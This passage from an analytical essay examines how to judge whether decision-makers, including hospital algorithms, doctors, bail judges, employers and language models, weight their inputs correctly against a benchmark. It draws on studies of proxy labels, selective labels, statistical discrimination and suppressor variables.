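Judging whether a system responds too strongly to an input requires a benchmark, and the benchmark depends on which recorded outcome is used to represent the target. If that outcome is itself a proxy, P2 (the premise that benchmark weights describe the intended target) fails.

### A health algorithm trained on cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find candidates. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one at a large academic hospital.

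The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but does not use race. Its developer trained it to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. For the programme, the hospital automatically identifies patients whose scores are above the 97th percentile and asks doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers had scores, spending and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, and compared patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory results also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. Yet their subsequent costs hardly differed. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

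Both results hold because less was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, by $1,801 a year. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as distrust of doctors and unequal treatment by them. An accurate prediction of spending therefore understates how ill Black patients are.

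Comparing the algorithm's weights with the drivers of cost would not have revealed a problem. In an invented example, next year's spending is $2,000 for each chronic condition plus $300 for each specialist visit in the past year, because people who can easily see specialists keep seeing them. Need depends only on the number of conditions. An algorithm that predicts spending perfectly has weights of 2,000 and 300, which match the spending benchmark. If the benchmark is need, the correct weight for a visit is zero, and more data on spending would never reveal this mistake. The algorithm ranks a patient with three conditions and ten visits ($9,000) above one with four conditions and two visits ($8,600), even though the second patient has greater need.

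The developer had reasons for choosing cost. The programme is partly meant to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it also measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

### Changing the label

A label is the outcome a model learns to predict. To see how much the choice of label matters, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way, each on a different label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

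| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The proportion of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. The models differ by less than five percentage points on each outcome, however, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could easily think the labels were interchangeable.

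Human review did little to correct the original score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If doctors had enrolled the same number of patients at each score but picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions, the figure would have been 26.9%.

The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health with cost. They kept the inputs and training process the same, and the excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

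Health labels are proxies too. A chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients with poor access to care may be sicker than they appear. The programme is also meant to help people, and extra nursing doesn't necessarily help the sickest patients most. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume it does, because estimating each patient's benefit is much harder than predicting illness.

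Decisions can also change the outcome. If the programme keeps its patients healthy, their later records will look like those of patients who never needed it. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) point out that existing corrections for proxy outcomes were not designed for such settings, and propose one that is. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of the programme on their health measures.

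### Comparing doctors' choices with heart-attack risk

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019, revised 2023) compare weights with outcomes in more detail in *Diagnosing Physician Error*. They studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large, top-ranked hospital between 2010 and 2015. The decision was whether to test a patient for a blocked coronary artery, and the outcome was whether the test found one. Doctors tested patients after 2.9% of visits, using either a stress test, which monitors the heart under exertion, or catheterisation, an invasive procedure that can find and treat a blockage. They counted a test as positive if it led to a stent or bypass surgery, which 14.6% of tests did.

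A model trained on tested patients predicted positive results from 16,405 characteristics known at the start of the visit. Among new patients whom doctors had tested, the share of positive results rose from 1% in the tenth with the lowest predicted risk to 55% in the tenth with the highest. Tests on the lowest-risk fifth cost about $1.35 million for each year of life they saved, so doctors were testing many people who had little to gain.

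To find out how doctors' use of information differed from the benchmark, Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a series of linear risk models, each with a different number of variables. The model with 224 variables best predicted test results, while the one with 49 best predicted whom doctors would test. The larger model's additional risk information helped predict results but not doctors' choices.

The comparison suggests that doctors miss risk that is spread over many weak signs. It doesn't show that they consult 49 facts. The researchers fitted every model in the series to test results, so a doctor who also used hundreds of facts unrelated to blockages could produce the same pattern. Which variables a model uses is less informative than how many it uses, because the method chooses somewhat arbitrarily among correlated inputs. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) similarly notes that equally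 accurate models of judges' decisions can use completely different variables. A single model's weights are therefore an unreliable benchmark, even when the model predicts well.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared how strongly each of the 49 variables correlated with testing and with positive results. In the lens model, these correlations are called utilisation and ecological validity, respectively. The two rose together fairly closely, with an R² of 0.433, so doctors seemed to use these variables reasonably well. Chest pain was a clear exception because it was much more strongly related to testing than to positive results.

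### Testing one class of inputs at a time

Simple correlations can hide wrong weights when inputs are correlated, so the researchers also used a regression:

T = β₀ + β₁ · (full risk) + β₂ · (risk from one class of inputs)

T is 1 if the doctor tests the patient and 0 otherwise. Full risk is the prediction from all the inputs. The other risk is the prediction from a separate model that uses only one class of inputs, such as symptoms.

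Suppose two patients both have a full risk of 10%, but one's risk comes mostly from symptoms and the other's from old laboratory results. A doctor who weighted everything by its relationship to blockages would be equally likely to test either, and β₂ would be zero. A positive β₂ means doctors give symptoms more weight than the benchmark does, and a negative β₂ means they give them less. This tests a whole class of inputs without estimating thousands of separate weights. The researchers confirmed that the symptom-only prediction did not help predict test results once the regression included full risk. Otherwise, a positive β₂ could have meant that the full model had missed something about symptoms.

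Doctors overweighted symptoms and, to a lesser extent, demographic characteristics. With the other predictions held fixed, they were 5.26 percentage points more likely to test patients in the top quarter of symptom risk, a large difference given that they test patients in only 2.9% of visits. At equal predicted risk, chest pain alone raised the chance of a test by 16 percentage points. Doctors underweighted past laboratory results and vital signs.

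Doctors might overweight symptoms because symptoms are the most noticeable thing about a patient, or because some of them fit the stereotype of a heart attack. To test these explanations, Mullainathan and Obermeyer identified nine symptoms, including chest pain and shortness of breath, that are more common in patients with a blockage than in others. When they added a risk prediction based only on those nine, the coefficient on symptoms in general became small and statistically insignificant, which favours the stereotype explanation.

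### Outcomes that nobody observed

These comparisons depend on predicted risk, which the model learned mainly from patients doctors had chosen to test. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome is available only for cases the decision-maker selected. A research funder has the same problem, since it never learns whether a rejected study would have held up.

Selective labels are most misleading when the decision-maker also has private information (information missing from the data). An emergency doctor sees how the patient looks, hears about the symptoms and often reads an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, but the main model's inputs included none of this.

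Together, the two problems can make sensible doctors look biased. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive with chest pain and 1,000 with nausea. Doctors test everyone with chest pain, and 10% have a blockage. They give the patients with nausea an ECG and test only the 100 whose trace is abnormal, of whom 10% have a blockage. Among the other 900, the rate is 1%. A model trained on the test results without the ECGs predicts a 10% risk for both symptoms. Because doctors test all the patients with chest pain but only a tenth of those with nausea, they appear to greatly overweight chest pain. But the true average risk with nausea is only 1.9%, and the doctors tested the nausea patients at higher risk.

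The real data show signs of this problem. Taken literally, the model's predictions implied that testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had left untested would produce 2,738 more positive results. Doctors had found 266 in the same sample, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered the prediction implausible. When they added ECG traces to the model for patients who had one on file, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients and for all of the highest-risk untested ones, so doctors evidently had good reasons for skipping many of the tests.

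Private information and faulty records affect studies of judges in the same way. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* includes a manual review of a sample of decisions that the recorded data could not explain. Every one was explained by a data or form error, charges in another county that the dataset omitted, or case details that judges had mentioned but the structured data lacked. An analyst who assumed the data were complete would have wrongly blamed the judges for the mismatch between the data and their decisions.

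### Using later illness to check the benchmark

Because of these problems, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the model to pick out groups of patients and then looked at what happened to them, rather than treating disagreement with the model as proof of a mistake. For untested patients, they counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and delayed diagnoses of heart attack within 30 days. These events should have been rare if doctors had skipped tests because they had reassuring information the model lacked.

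Among all eligible untested patients, 1.1% had such an event, below the 2% at which clinical guidelines recommend considering a test. In the group with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% did. That group contained only 0.15% of untested patients, but the rate was still 6.8% in the next group, which was five times as large. The model overestimated the risk of untested patients but still correctly identified some whom doctors should have worried about.

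A patient can be at high risk and still be a poor candidate for testing, such as when they are too frail for the treatment that would follow. The researchers had excluded patients aged 80 or over and those with certain serious illnesses, but a doctor might notice frailty that isn't in the records. They therefore looked for signs that doctors had suspected a heart problem. Even a patient who can't have surgery should get an ECG if a doctor suspects a blockage, because the result guides medication and monitoring. Among high-risk untested patients, 4.3% of those who had not had an ECG had a cardiac event within 30 days, as did 6.6% of those who had not had a troponin test, a blood test for damage to heart muscle. Frailty can't easily explain these cases, since doctors had not ordered even the cheap tests that a suspected heart problem would call for.

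### A natural experiment across shifts

None of this shows directly that more testing would have helped. To find out, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used differences between shifts. Triage nurses vary in what they notice and pass on to doctors, so a patient's chance of getting a test depends partly on who is working. The researchers compared patients who arrived on high-testing and low-testing shifts, controlling for arrival time and predicted risk.

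Across all patients, more testing had no detectable effect on health. But among those at high predicted risk, the group expected to benefit under the benchmark, mortality over the following year was about 2.5 percentage points lower for those seen on the highest-testing shifts than for those seen on the lowest, a relative reduction of 32%.

The comparison assumes that similar patients arrive on each kind of shift. Age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease did not differ significantly across shifts, and the difference in predicted risk was tiny. The comparison also assumes that the shift affects long-term health only through testing, which is harder to check. The researchers argue that a better triage team would have helped other patients too, but a team that is especially alert to heart trouble might improve several parts of high-risk patients' care.

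The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction. In one example from the study, a high-risk patient arriving on a Monday evening had a 19.9% chance of getting a test on the highest-testing tenth of shifts and a 16.8% chance on the lowest. Those three extra tests per hundred patients could hardly prevent 2.5 deaths. Another estimate in the study compares quarters of shifts and captures more of the variation between them. It gives a 32.3% chance on the highest-testing quarter and 5.8% on the lowest. By those figures, roughly one extra test in ten would prevent a death within a year, which is still a very large benefit.

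The follow-up of untested patients and the shift comparison give good evidence that doctors overlook some high-risk patients, but they don't establish how much doctors overweight a particular symptom. The estimate of 16 points for chest pain still depends on predicted risk, and part of it could arise in the same way as the false bias in the nausea example. The model used follow-up data on untested patients as well as test results, which should reduce this error but may not remove it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer say that the findings on bias "must be taken as suggestive", because observed and unobserved variables may be related in complex ways.

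### Aims that the outcome leaves out

A decision-maker with accurate predictions may still depart from the benchmark because of an aim that the outcome doesn't measure. For example, hospitals often pay doctors for each test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer describe a doctor who orders a test whenever the patient's perceived risk exceeds a threshold. Payment lowers the threshold, so the doctor tests more low-risk patients, but it gives the doctor no reason to skip high-risk ones. A doctor who misjudges risk ranks patients in the wrong order, and so may test low-risk patients and skip high-risk ones. The researchers found both errors, so payment can't be the whole explanation.

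The distinction affects the remedy, because paying doctors less for tests raises their threshold for testing without correcting how they rank patients. Doctors on low-testing shifts tested 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients, compared with 3.0% on high-testing shifts, but they also tested only 5.8% of the highest-risk patients, compared with 32.3%.

Other aims are harder to rule out. Obermeyer's slides for *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, a talk on this joint work with Mullainathan, describe missed heart attacks as still a top malpractice claim. Doctors who expect a lawsuit to be more likely when the patient had complained of chest pain might knowingly use a lower risk threshold for testing these patients. They would then be overweighting chest pain to protect themselves, even if they judged the risk perfectly. But more experienced doctors matched their tests to risk more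 closely, which is consistent with a mistake that practice can correct. The researchers acknowledge that this result is only a correlation.

Ribers and Ullrich (2020), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*, tried to estimate doctors' aims and skill separately. They studied Danish general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics for suspected urinary tract infections. Laboratory results arrived several days later whether or not the doctor had prescribed, so the researchers saw outcomes for both groups of patients. Some selection remained because doctors chose which samples to send to the laboratory.

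Antibiotics cure the patient but add to bacterial resistance, so two equally skilled doctors may prescribe at different rates if they weigh these effects differently. For each clinic, Ribers and Ullrich estimated how accurate the doctors' information was and how much they cared about resistance. On average, doctors valued avoiding one prescription's contribution to resistance at 0.56 times the benefit of curing one patient. Over a third did not use the information in patients' recorded characteristics and histories.

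Ribers and Ullrich then simulated two policies that each reduced prescriptions by about 25%. Giving doctors machine-learning predictions cut the number of treated infections by 13.2%, while making them care more about resistance cut it by 20.0%. The estimates depend on the researchers' model of how doctors decide, but they illustrate how two systems that look equally wasteful may need different corrections.

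### When choices can prove a mistake

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) worked out what an analyst must assume before calling such a departure a mistake. His main example is a judge who decides whether to release defendants before trial. Researchers can see whether released defendants later appear in court, but not what detained defendants would have done. The judge may also have private information, and researchers don't know exactly how the judge weighs needless detention against a missed court date.

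Suppose the judge predicts accurately and releases everyone whose chance of failing to appear is below some threshold. Every released defendant is then at or below the threshold and every detained one is at or above it, whatever private information went into the predictions. The same must be true of group averages. So, among defendants to whom the judge applies the same threshold,

highest failure rate in any released group ≤ lowest ceiling on the failure rate in any detained group

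The ceiling is the highest failure rate the detained group could have had, given the evidence. If the inequality fails, the judge must have released some defendants riskier than some of those detained. Rambachan also proves that, for a broad class of aims, if the inequality holds, some combination of thresholds and private information would justify every decision.

The analyst must therefore assume that certain characteristics affect the judge's prediction but not the threshold. Otherwise, a judge who releases risky teenagers may be underestimating their risk or may believe that jail does teenagers more harm. Researchers who study bail, for example, often allow the threshold to depend on race but not on a defendant's history of missing court dates, so they compare only defendants of the same race.

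The analyst also needs a ceiling below 100%. If every detained defendant might have failed to appear, no pattern of releases could count as a mistake. Random assignment of cases to judges can supply the ceiling, because lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would detain, and the outcomes of those defendants can be observed. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants in some group, and 10% of those released fail to appear, which is 9% of the group. Even if all the detained defendants would have failed to appear, the group's failure rate would be at most 19%.

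A strict judge who receives similar cases releases half of the group, and 8% of those released fail to appear, which is 4% of the group. The detained half could then add at most another 15% of the group, so no more than 30% of those detained would have failed to appear. If the same judge releases a different group of the same race and 35% of them fail to appear, the judge has wrongly ranked that group as lower risk than the detained defendants.

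Using data from New York City, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. This is a lower bound, because the test doesn't count mistakes that a permitted aim or private information could explain. In the 2022 version of the paper, he finds that these judges responded too little to the difference between predictably low-risk and high-risk defendants. He also estimates there that letting an algorithm decide only where the mistakes occurred would do at least as well as the judges. Replacing the judges entirely with the algorithm could do much worse, depending on how one weighs detention against missed court dates.

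A failed test is evidence that the judge predicts inaccurately, that the analyst's assumption about the judge's aims is wrong, or both. A judge who predicts accurately but is deliberately harsher on people charged with violent crimes could fail if the analyst had assumed that charges don't affect the threshold. *Man and machine* (2026) notes that decisions to release or jail people often involve considerations besides the risk of reoffending. Rambachan suggests repeating the test under different assumptions about which characteristics affect the judge's aims.

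If fear of lawsuits lowers doctors' threshold for testing patients with chest pain, comparing these patients with others can't prove that the doctors misjudged their risk. Comparing patients within the chest-pain group could provide stronger evidence. If doctors tested some of them but not others who were predictably at higher risk, a lower threshold for chest pain would not explain the choice.

### Language models and human benchmarks

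Auditing a language model is easier in one way, because the auditor can get a decision from it on every case, but the auditor still needs a source of outcomes. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared language models with physicians on whether patients in clinical scenarios should manage at home, come in for a visit or receive medical resources. Most models were about as accurate as clinicians on the original scenarios, but most also recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians. Superficial changes to how a patient presented often increased this tendency.

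A model may recommend care readily because it uses a lower threshold, treating a missed illness as worse than a wasted appointment. A lower threshold alone doesn't explain why superficial changes would alter its advice. If those changes carry no medical information, their benchmark weight is zero, so the model's response to them is better evidence of misweighting than a general readiness to recommend care.

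Agreement with physicians would not show that a model weights its inputs correctly either. If doctors overweight chest pain, a model that overweights it equally will match them. Obermeyer warns in his slides that training AI on human labels will replicate human errors and even scale them up. Reward-model benchmarks based on human preferences have the same weakness when the target is something else, such as truth. Where physical outcomes exist, such as a blocked artery, they can be used to check both the human benchmark and the model.

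## Why the best predictor need not weight inputs by their causal effects

P3, the premise that a system pursuing its target well would weight its inputs as the benchmark does, depends on what the benchmark measures. The "true drivers" of an outcome can mean the things that cause it or the things that help predict it. For example, a thermometer reading helps a doctor predict whether a patient has an infection, but it doesn't cause the infection. A doctor who ignored the reading for that reason would make worse diagnoses.

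Like the doctor, a funder choosing among finished proposals only needs to predict the outcome. Causal effects matter when a system recommends changes to a proposal. For example, adding a famous partner in name only may raise the predicted chance of success without improving the study.

### Prestige as noisy evidence

Suppose a proposal's quality, q, has a variance of 1. The funder can't observe q but has a merit reading, such as a reviewer's grade, that equals q plus noise with a variance of 1. Good researchers also tend to work at famous institutions, so we model prestige as q plus separate noise with a variance of 1. Prestige has no effect on the outcome.

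The best linear estimate of q is the weighted sum of the two inputs with the smallest average squared error. Each input has a variance of 2, and each has a covariance of 1 with the other input and with q. The weights of the merit reading (w_m) and of prestige (w_p) therefore solve

2·w_m + w_p = 1
w_m + 2·w_p = 1

which gives each input a weight of 1/3. If a better review process cuts the noise in the merit reading to 0.25, the 2 in the first equation becomes 1.25, and the weights become 2/3 for merit and 1/6 for prestige.

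An auditor who used effects on the outcome as the benchmark would conclude that prestige should have zero weight and fault the best possible estimate. The merit reading should also have zero weight by that standard, since changing a grade doesn't improve a proposal. P3 is therefore false for predictions if the benchmark weights are effects on the outcome. It is much more plausible if they are the weights of the best predictor that uses the same inputs. The noise here is in the system's own evidence, unlike the observer's measurement error, which can make a system seem to use prestige when it doesn't.

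### What should happen when the evidence improves

The example suggests a way to test whether a system uses prestige only as evidence of quality. If it does, its weight on prestige should fall as direct evidence of quality improves. If it favors prestige for its own sake, the weight need not fall, and some of it should remain even when the direct evidence is perfect.

The table gives the weight on prestige in three systems. The first makes the best estimate of q. The second makes the same estimate and adds a bonus of 0.5 for each unit of prestige. The third is designed only to estimate q, but it uses an incorrect variance of 0.1 for the noise in prestige.

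| Noise variance of the merit reading | Best estimate | Best estimate plus bonus | Overrates prestige as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The second and third systems put the same excess weight on prestige in the first two rows. Their weights differ clearly only when the merit reading is nearly perfect, so modestly improving the evidence may not be enough to tell whether a system values prestige or misjudges it.

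The test also works only if the system can adjust. A fixed formula will keep its old weights, so the funder would have to retrain the model on the better grades. The analyst must include the merit reading in the regression too. If the analyst regresses the best estimate on prestige alone, the fitted weight is w_p + w_m/2, which is 0.5 both before and after the improvement. The merit reading gains twice the weight that prestige loses, and half of that gain is added to the fitted weight of prestige, which cancels the loss.

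### Taste and inference in labour markets

Economists draw a similar distinction when they study discrimination. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, describes the two classic theories. In Gary Becker's taste-based theory, an employer dislikes hiring members of a group even though they are equally productive. In Edmund Phelps's theory of statistical discrimination, the employer cares only about productivity but can't observe it fully, and so uses group membership as evidence. The employer's estimate is

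estimate = k × (worker's own signal) + (1 − k) × (average of the worker's group)

where k is the variance of productivity within the group divided by that variance plus the variance of the signal's noise. If the two variances are equal, k is 0.5. Two workers with identical signals, from groups whose averages differ by 10 points, then get estimates 5 points apart. If the noise variance falls to a quarter of the productivity variance, k rises to 0.8 and the gap shrinks to 2 points. An employer acting on taste would have no reason to shrink it.

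Groups with the same average can also get different treatment if the signal is noisier for one of them. If k is 0.5 for one group and 0.8 for the other, a worker whose signal is 10 points above average gets credit for 5 points in the first group and 8 in the second. For a worker whose signal is 10 points below average, the estimate drops by 5 points in the first group and 8 in the second. Both groups have the same average estimate, so an auditor who looked for a single weight on group membership would find nothing.

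Altonji and Pierret (2001), in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, tested whether employers infer ability from schooling. They used a survey of 2,976 young American men that included scores on a military aptitude test, which employers generally couldn't see. If employers do infer ability from schooling, the weight on schooling should fall with experience, as employers learn about the worker, and the weight on the test score should rise. Over the first ten years of work, the wage gain from an extra year of schooling fell from about 8% to 6%, while the gain from a test score one standard deviation higher rose from roughly zero to 7%. When the regression held the effect of the test score constant over time, the weight on schooling hardly changed, much as the weight on prestige stays at 0.5 in the regression that leaves out merit.

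The fall in the weight on schooling was about 1.9 times its standard error, so on its own it is only suggestive. Differences in training could also explain why the test score became more important, but they don't easily explain why schooling became less important, since more educated workers usually get more training.

Race followed a different pattern. With test scores and schooling controlled, the estimated wage gap between Black and white men was about zero at the start of their careers and widened by roughly 12% over ten years. If employers had used race as evidence, there would have been a gap at the start. Altonji and Pierret conclude that statistical discrimination by race played a fairly small part in wages, but the estimate of the initial gap is imprecise, and the study didn't cover hiring. They also note that discrimination might increase in higher-level jobs, which would also widen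 the gap.

### Mistaken beliefs that look like tastes

The system in the table that overrates prestige fits neither theory, because it makes an inference but a bad one. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) shows that researchers who assume accurate beliefs will mistake this error for a taste. Fewer than 7% of the economics papers on discrimination in its review, which covers 1990 to 2018, allowed for inaccurate beliefs in the analysis. Inferring from excess weight that a system optimises the signal, as in P4, also assumes accurate beliefs.

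Bohren and colleagues propose three ways to separate the explanations: asking evaluators what they believe, giving them accurate information, or giving them more evidence. Giving more evidence can show how large the part that comes from preferences is, but not which belief is wrong. An employer might underestimate a group's average productivity or the reliability of its signals. The added evidence must also be of the same kind, such as more customer reviews. If the employer sees a test score and then an educational history, new beliefs about how to read each can affect the result.

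Mistaken beliefs can account for much of a real disparity. On Airbnb, hosts from ethnic minorities charged 3.2% less than other hosts for comparable listings in the same neighbourhood. In *Can Information Reduce Ethnic Discrimination?*, Laouénan and Rathelot (2022) applied Altonji and Pierret's approach using the build-up of guest ratings. They estimate that the gap would disappear if guests knew everything about a listing's quality, and that inaccurate beliefs about the groups' averages account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points.

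### Language models under the same test

Some language models rely less on sociodemographic labels when they have better evidence, roughly as a system would if it used the labels to infer missing information. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026), six models acted as school counsellors and rated invented students on four-point scales. The researchers compared ratings of "a student" with ratings of the same student labelled, for example, low-income or Asian. The average effect of the label was 0.19 points when the student's description was vague and 0.07 points when it included measures such as grades and attendance.

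There are possible reasons other than inference. With only four rating options, clear evidence can lead to the same rating for every student, hiding differences that a finer scale would reveal. When the description was vague but negative, nearly every group label raised the rating above the unlabelled student's. Group averages can't easily explain this, since the groups could hardly all be better than students in general.

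Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, compared language models more directly with a predictive benchmark. They asked four models which of two simulated patients should have priority. Each prompt included 80 other patients with known risk scores. Some numeric fields always predicted risk. Others differed on average between two hidden groups, and the researchers controlled how well these group-linked fields predicted risk. They changed one patient's group-linked fields to the values that patient would have had in the other group, and measured how often the choice changed in that patient's favour. They then compared the result with that of a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same 80 patients.

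When the group-linked fields predicted nothing, the regression's average reliance on them was zero, but the models' reliance was between 21 and 29 percentage points. The researchers then made the fields more predictive, until the regression's reliance reached 23 points. Across three of the models, reliance rose by an average of only 0.05 points for each one-point rise in the regression's reliance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reliance fell from 24 points to 21, so it was almost entirely excessive at first and about right at the end.

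The models may still have been estimating the patients' risk, even with a weight that ignores the evidence. In a further experiment that supports this simpler explanation, Wu and Xiao divided each useless group-linked field into four categories and displayed them either as levels 1 to 4 or as arbitrary two-letter codes.

| Model | Reliance with original numbers (points) | With ordered levels | With arbitrary codes |
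|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 26.8 | 10.1 |

The levels and the codes carry the same information, so the difference between them comes from how that information is displayed. The models probably treat a higher number as a sign of greater need. The difference was statistically clear for every model except DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It doesn't explain all of the excess, at least for Qwen3.7-max, but it is a reason not to take a persistent weight as proof of a different aim.

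The models could also overreact to inputs that have no ordered scale. Wu and Xiao built a task from real hospital records and gave one type of insurance a known predictive weight. Switching a patient to that insurance should have changed the choice by 10.4 points, but it changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices by 40.3.

### Inputs that help by cancelling noise

An input can deserve a large weight even if it has no relationship with the outcome. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple case:

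input 1 = outcome + disturbance
input 2 = disturbance

Subtracting input 2 from input 1 recovers the outcome exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. Input 2 is a suppressor variable, an input that improves a prediction by removing noise from another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model needs age to identify an unusual reading.

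Prestige could play this role for a funder. Suppose reviewers' grades equal quality plus a bonus for fame, and prestige measures that bonus but is unrelated to quality. The best estimate of quality is then the grade minus prestige, which gives prestige a weight of −1. Across real proposals, this score equals quality and has no correlation with prestige. But if an auditor changes the institution named on a proposal and keeps the grade fixed, the more famous version scores lower, which looks like bias against famous institutions. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about hiring, where a weight on a protected attribute may mean that a model uses the attribute to predict performance, or that it removes the attribute's influence from other inputs.

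The size of an input's weight doesn't show whether the input carries information about the outcome or only helps cancel noise in another input. Suppose only input 1 carries information about the outcome, and its noise is partly shared with input 2. The best weight on input 2 is then −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight on input 1, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. If c is 0.5 and the noise in input 1 is ten times as large, the weight on the uninformative input is five times the size of the weight on the informative one. Deleting the uninformative input would also make the predictions worse, so an auditor who tests importance by deleting inputs could easily conclude that it predicts the outcome.

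An auditor could instead measure the covariance between each input and the model's output. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that this method assigns no importance to a suppressor. But it also assigns importance to prestige when a system uses only merit and the two are correlated, so an auditor who suspects a suppressor also needs the causal weight.

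### Equally good models with different weights

Even the best predictor's weights can depend on how developers train it. Many training methods use regularisation, which penalises large weights so that a model doesn't fit the quirks of its training data. Ridge regression, for example, penalises the sum of the squared weights. Tschantz points out that such a method may use a correlated stand-in even when the variable it stands in for is available.

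Ridge regression tends to split weight between correlated inputs because it penalizes the sum of squared weights, which is smaller for two weights of 0.5 than for a single weight of 1. Suppose the outcome equals merit exactly, and merit and prestige each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.9. Ordinary regression gives merit a weight of 1 and prestige a weight of zero. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squares gives them weights of about 0.73 and 0.23. The mean squared error is only 1.5% of the outcome's variance, so prestige gets a substantial weight with little loss of accuracy. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights would keep prestige at zero.

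In noisy data, many sets of weights can predict almost equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes the effect as common in real datasets, where models of similar accuracy can differ greatly in which variables matter most to their predictions. Combining the good models doesn't necessarily identify a single set of weights, because several different combinations may also fit the data well, as *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) notes.

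In the earlier example, success equals 0.8 times merit plus noise with a variance of 0.36, and merit and prestige correlate at 0.9. A model with the correct weights, 0.8 on merit and 0 on prestige, explains 64.0% of the variation in success, while a model with weights of 0.6 and 0.2 explains 63.2%. With 100 recorded outcomes, the standard error of the weight on prestige is about 0.14, which is too large to distinguish the two models reliably.

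P3 should therefore compare the system's weights with a range of weights. If the auditor accepts any linear model whose squared error is within 2% of the best model's, the weight on prestige can range from about −0.19 to 0.19. A weight of 0.15 would then be no evidence that the system optimizes for anything other than success, while a weight of 0.6 would still be clearly excessive.

### Accurate weights that may still be wrong

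Even a system that gives prestige exactly its predictive weight can become much less accurate if the link between prestige and quality changes. In the noisy-evidence example, the estimate that uses both inputs has an average squared error of 0.33, compared with 0.50 for the best estimate from the merit reading alone. Suppose prestige keeps the same variance but stops being related to quality, perhaps because weak applicants start buying famous affiliations. If the system keeps its old weights, its error rises to 0.78, which is worse than the 0.50 it could have achieved without prestige.

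That is a reason to monitor the correlation, but not always a reason to exclude prestige. If these are the only two possibilities, using prestige at full weight gives a lower expected error unless the chance of a break is above 37.5%. The funder can also retrain the model after a break, and a model that used prestige only as evidence would then give it no weight. Merit readings can become less reliable too, because applicants can learn to write whatever earns high grades.

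The problem is harder when the system helps create the correlation it relies on. Onuchic describes a model by Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury in which employers expect fewer members of one group to have acquired a skill. Those workers then have less to gain from acquiring it, so fewer of them do, and the employers' belief comes true. A funder could similarly make prestige predictive by giving most of its money to famous institutions, which can then afford the large samples that make findings hold up. The weight on prestige would be accurate, but partly because of the funder's own past decisions. To find out how much those decisions contributed, the funder would need to support some comparable proposals from less famous institutions and see how they turn out.

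The moral objection is that people may be owed judgment on their own merits, even if the statistics about their group are correct. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) describes the problem using a model based on work by Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain. In the model, a rational decision-maker treats people with equal expected ability equally, but people with equal true ability get systematically different results depending on their group. For example, a capable applicant from an obscure university is rated lower because of the average ability of other applicants from there.

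One reply is that every prediction generalises from other people. A high grade counts in an applicant's favour only because earlier proposals with high grades did well. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because applicants earn a grade with their own proposal but have much less control over their institution's average.

In the same model, hiding group membership has no effect because the other inputs already account for the difference between the groups, but more precise signals for the group with the lower average can remove the disparity completely. Onuchic notes that employers can often choose how they learn about workers, so poor information doesn't always excuse their reliance on group averages.

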